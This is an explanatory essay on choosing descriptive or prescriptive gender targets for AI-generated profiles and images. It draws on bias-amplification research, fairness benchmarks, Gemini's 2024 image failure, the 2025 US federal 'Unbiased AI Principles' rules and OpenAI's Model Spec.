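The measurements don't support the assumption that an untouched model is accurate, which is the basis of the case for leaving its outputs alone. A developer has to adjust the model whether they want the engineers in its stories to resemble real engineers or want half of them to be women.

"Untouched" also has no clear meaning for a finished product. Somebody sets the temperature, writes the example answers and decides what to reward, and any of these choices can change how many women appear. OLMo 7B leaned toward men before tuning and toward women afterwards, so a company that wanted to leave it alone would first have to pick a version.

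So a descriptive target takes work, just as a prescriptive one does. That is no reason to prefer either, but it means nobody can defend a descriptive target as requiring no intervention.

### Correcting a model toward its data

Zhao and colleagues, who first measured amplification in photo labels, also built a correction for it. They wanted the gender shares in the model's labels to match those in the training pictures. The difficulty is that a share only exists over many pictures. No single label of a cook as a woman is too skewed, so the correction has to work on the whole set at once. Zhao and colleagues did this in a loop:

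1. Set a range for each activity. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training pictures, so with a margin of 5 points their share of the labels should be between 28% and 38%.
2. Label every picture in the usual way, choosing the combination of activity, person and objects with the highest score.
3. Work out men's share for each activity over all the pictures.
4. Where a share is out of range, lower the scores of the overused combination and raise those of the underused one.
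5. Label all the pictures again with the new scores, and repeat until every share is in range or 100 rounds have passed.

The size of the adjustment, λ, starts at zero and grows in each round in proportion to how far the share is out of range. If men are too rare among the cooks, the formula adds 0.72λ to the score for "man cooking" and subtracts 0.28λ from the score for "woman cooking", so the gap between the two scores changes by λ. If the model gives a picture 5.0 for a woman and 4.9 for a man, the label changes once λ passes 0.1. A picture with scores of 5.0 and 2.0 keeps its label until λ passes 3. Pictures with the closest scores change first, which is probably why the correction reduced accuracy so little.

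| Results on the test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activities outside the margin, out of 212 | 149 | 102 |
| Average amplification for activities | 4.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Accuracy for activities | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| Objects outside the margin, out of 66 | 38 | 16 |
| Average amplification for objects | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Accuracy for objects | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The correction barely reduced accuracy, but it left almost half of the activities out of range. Men's share of the cooks rose from 16% to 20%, short of the 28% that the margin required. The method worked least well on activities whose training pictures were only slightly skewed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias there came from how the pictures looked, which an adjustment that doesn't use the picture can't easily remove.

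The loop works equally well for other targets, because the developer enters the desired share as a number. Zhao and colleagues entered the share in the training data, but someone else could enter the share in the workforce, or 50%. The method can bring a model closer to a target, but developers need some other basis for choosing the target.

This method also can't be applied directly to a chatbot, which answers one person at a time without access to the whole batch. A developer could get a similar result by having software pick the engineer's gender at random, with a set probability, and pass it to the chatbot before it starts writing.

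### What a descriptive target has to name

The target "outputs should reflect reality" becomes testable when it specifies a population, a date and a tolerance. For example, a specification might require that when a request for an engineer in the United States leaves gender open, 15% of the profiles describe women, as in the 2023 workforce, give or take 3 percentage points. Van der Linden and colleagues used the 15% figure in their audit of invented workers.

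A tighter tolerance requires a larger test. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities will miss the 15% target by chance in a small sample. In most tests of 100 profiles, its share of women would fall between about 8% and 22%. With 1,000 profiles, the range narrows to about 13% to 17%. If a company promises to stay within 3 points, a test of 100 profiles is too small to show whether it has.

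A margin in percentage points can also be too loose for small groups. Five points either way makes little difference for an activity that men and women do about equally often, but in an occupation that is 4% women, it would let a model leave women out altogether. For small groups, it would be better to set the margin as a fraction of the real share.

Some targets may have no suitable figures. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, could not compare how often the models invented Black women with real figures, because the labour statistics they used don't report race and gender together. A model could match the share of women among engineers and the share of Black engineers while making every Black engineer a man, and their audit would not have caught it.

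A target that passes all these tests is precise, and a developer can meet it exactly, but it can still be the wrong target for the request.

### One request, six targets

Take the request "write a profile of an engineer". It names no gender, and the profile will normally include one.

| Target | What the developer has to measure | Women in 100 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Match the corpus | The gender of engineers in the training text | Whatever share the text has |
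| Match the world | Official figures for a named country and year | 15 |
| Balance the groups | Only the outputs, once someone has listed the groups | 50 |
| Give the best guess | Which gender is more common | 0 |
| Leave gender open | Whether names, pronouns or details give it away | None identified |
| Ask the user | How often people answer, and how often they give up | Whatever users choose |

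**Matching the corpus** suits someone who wants to know what the training text contains, such as a historian of engineering, but most users have no interest in that. The developer also has to decide which engineers in the text to count, and the share of women can depend heavily on that choice, as it did for the mechanics in Stable Diffusion's captions.

**Matching the world** gives a fair idea of the profession to people who read many profiles, but most people read only one. Even if a model exactly matches a workforce that is 85% men, a textbook author who asks it for ten engineers has about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of getting ten men. The author could not tell this model from one that exaggerates.

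**Balancing the groups** avoids that problem because it makes ten men in a row very unlikely. It needs no labour statistics, and it doesn't present engineering as a job for men. But it gives a false picture of who works as an engineer today, and the result depends on the list of groups. With four ethnic groups, each gets 25% of the profiles. Adding a fifth lowers each share to 20%, although nothing about engineers has changed.

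**The best guess** is a man every time. This user wants an invented person, so there is no fact to guess and leaving women out has no benefit.

**Leaving gender open** works well in a short English text. The profile can use a surname and "they", or let the engineer speak in the first person, though readers may still imagine a man. Gender is harder to leave open in a picture.

**Asking** gives each user what they want but adds a step. It makes sense for a single profile, but a question before every short story would soon become irritating. Asking also fails when software makes the requests, as in the audit by van der Linden and colleagues.

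I would rank the last two options first for a single profile, but a specification still needs a rule for cases where the model can neither leave gender open nor ask.

### How people respond to each kind of result

In 2015, Kay and colleagues compared three of these options for image search. Their *stereotype model* exaggerates the gender imbalance in each job, their *reality model* matches official figures, and their *balanced model* moves every job closer to an even split. They did not say which is best, but their experiments give some idea of the effects each would have.

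In one experiment, people saw eight pictures for an occupation, with the mix of men and women altered. They picked one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated the whole set. They tended to pick someone of the gender that dominates the job, and they gave higher ratings to sets that showed more of that gender. A company that adjusts its system to please users could therefore drift toward the stereotype model without anyone intending it.

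In another study, people first estimated the share of women in various occupations, and their estimates followed the official figures fairly closely. Two weeks later they saw an altered set of pictures and estimated again. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the new estimate on average. At that rate, raising the share of women in pictures of engineers from 15% to 50% would raise people's estimate of the share of women in engineering by about 2.5 percentage points.

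This is awkward for both sides, because one look at balanced pictures would mislead people very little about engineering and do equally little to change a stereotype. Kay and colleagues cite *cultivation theory*, the idea that repeated exposure to media shapes people's beliefs about the world, as a reason to expect larger effects over time. Their experiment measured only the immediate effect.

They also found a problem that targets for each gender's share would not fix. Many of the pictures of female construction workers were sexualized caricatures of people who almost certainly didn't work in construction. More generally, people rated pictures of a job's minority gender as slightly less professional and less appropriate. An image generator could draw exactly 15% of engineers as women and still make them look like models in costume. A specification therefore also needs a check on how the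 pictures portray people, whether it aims for reality or balance.

### Separate tests for facts and values

A developer also needs tests that match the chosen target, and many existing tests have no stated target. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. More than half measured associations, such as which jobs a model gives to women and to men, without specifying whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. In 32 of the 37, the ideal was to treat every group the same. Only three had a clear target and also required a model to recognize a difference between groups.

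Wang and colleagues therefore separate *descriptive* tests, which concern facts, from *normative* tests, which build in values. Two of their questions about jobs show the difference. The descriptive one is which of two racial groups was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020, which anyone can look up. The normative one is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit management analysts from either of two groups. The answer depends on one's view of affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues accept that some people will prefer other values to the ones they chose.

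They wrote four sets of descriptive questions and four sets of normative ones, with 2,000 questions in each. In half of each set, the right answer picks out one group. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups don't differ. They use two scores:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those right answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model wrongly picks a group in the second half.

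Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 900, or about 0.67. A model that always answers that the groups are the same has a difference awareness of zero. Random answers score about 0.33 on both.

They tested ten models in late 2024. On two popular older tests, GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99 and Google's Gemma-2 9b between 0.95 and 1. On the new tests, the same two models seldom scored above 0.75. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but capability showed no clear relationship with difference awareness.

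When Wang and colleagues added instructions to be unbiased to the prompts of three larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then wrongly answer that neither gender was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models found differences where there were none.

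A blanket instruction is therefore a poor way to get both accuracy and fairness. The tests are limited, though, because they are multiple choice, half of them are specific to the United States, and the models tested are two years old. A model that can pick the right figure for the share of engineers who are women might still write profiles of engineers in which 78% are women, as Gemini 2.5 did.

Wang and colleagues left requests like the engineer profile out of their tests because it's unclear whether the answer should be descriptive or normative. For translation, they too favour showing the user several options.

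### Gemini's soldiers and the federal rules

In the best-known failure of a diversity rule, Google's Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers in 2024. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to separate fair differentiation from harmful prejudice. In two similar chatbot cases they cite, Gemini suggested casting Benedict Cumberbatch as the last emperor of China, and Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

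A rule that balances the groups might be reasonable for "an engineer". It needs an exception for requests that already determine which group to show, and many of those do so without naming the group. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, but the army and the date largely determine it. A specification can state the exception in a sentence, but the model then has to recognize every request it covers.

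In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order cites the episode, or one very like it, as part of its justification. It describes an unnamed "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

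The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to respond truthfully to requests for factual information or analysis and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

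Truth-seeking is close to a descriptive target for factual questions. The order is less clear about the engineer. Someone who asks for an invented profile isn't looking for factual information, so the first principle may not apply. The second covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally, and nobody has done that if a model makes every engineer a man because of its sampling settings. On a plain reading, then, a model could exaggerate the gender imbalance among engineers without breaching either principle.

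A developer who fixed that exaggeration might be less clearly in compliance with the order. The order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Raising women's share of the engineers from zero to the true 15% changes representation by sex but makes the outputs more accurate. The order doesn't address this case, and it mentions inaccuracy only as a result of ideology.

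The White House budget office issued the detailed rules in December 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a feedback channel. An agency can also ask for more, including the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for removing the system.

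None of this sets a baseline or a tolerance. A vendor could test its model against the workforce, against an even split or only on political topics, and any of these would count as documentation under the guidance. The order's leading example involved pictures, but the guidance applies in full only to language models, and agencies need only draw on it for image generators "where practicable". The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have begun to put it into effect. In a May 2026 letter on its purchasing, the Department of Energy (2026) states that agencies must enforce both principles.

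### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier 2025 version, lists "Uphold fairness" and "Assume an objective point of view" among that version's rules. The second is a user-level rule, which users can override with their own instructions.

For a factual question about engineers, the objectivity and fairness rules call for the same answer, since an accurate answer isn't unfair to anyone. They may conflict when the model invents an engineer. One developer could think objectivity requires 15% of invented engineers to be women and fairness requires 50%, while another could think that neither rule is about shares at all. Someone has to turn such rules into a number, or decide that none is needed, before anyone can test a model against them.

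OpenAI has also explained why it doesn't want its models to pursue the good of society on their own initiative. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a company that trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a reason to follow a user who asks for a female engineer, or for ten engineers with the same proportion of men and women as the workforce. It gives less guidance when the user states no preference, because the model will produce some mix of men and women whatever the company decides.

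OpenAI keeps revising the specification. An update on August 18, 2026 clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). That could matter when a user asks why there are no women engineers, because an accurate answer has to begin by correcting the premise. OpenAI has also released some of the prompts it uses to test its models against the document, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. These prompts let outsiders see how the company interprets words such as "fairness".

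### Which default?

A default only matters when the user hasn't made their wishes clear, but that covers a great many requests.

The case for a descriptive default is that it gives people true information and that outsiders can check it. A company that publishes its population, date and tolerance can't quietly change its target when the results are embarrassing. People also disagree more about how society should look than about how many engineers are women. But a descriptive default depends on statistics that may not exist, particularly for small groups and for narrow job categories in most countries. It also applies a standard of accuracy when nobody was looking for information about the workforce, as in a request for a bedtime story about an engineer.

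One argument for a prescriptive default is that a model that draws half the engineers as women hasn't told anyone anything false if the user didn't ask for a fact. Such pictures may also make the job look open to a girl who is thinking about it, although the small effect that Kay and colleagues measured gives only weak support for this. One argument against the default is that many people will take a large set of pictures as a guide to reality whether or not they asked for one. Van der Linden and colleagues also warn that making skewed occupations look more balanced can hide deeper disparities. Users who don't share the values behind the default will resent it.

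A rule that varies by task avoids the worst failures of both approaches. The model would answer questions about the workforce with official figures, and invented patients for medical students would follow the real pattern of each disease. Programs that screen job applicants would treat identical applications identically. Translation programs would show both the masculine and feminine forms where they can. When a request for a story or picture leaves gender open, the model would vary it, ask, or follow a published share for each gender.

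Wang and colleagues' results support this approach, since the instructions that helped with one kind of question often hurt with the other. The results also show its main weakness, that a model has to work out what kind of request it has received. The models they tested often failed to do this even on multiple-choice questions, where the wording made the difference fairly clear.

Real requests are often less clear. A teacher who wants pictures of ten engineers for a careers leaflet may want pupils to learn what the profession is like and also to feel that they could join it. With 15% women, the leaflet would show one or two women, and with an even split it would show five. The teacher could reasonably choose either, and could print the real figure beside the pictures. The model should ask which the teacher wants if it can. Otherwise, the developer's default determines what the pupils see,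 and the teacher should at least be able to find out what it is.
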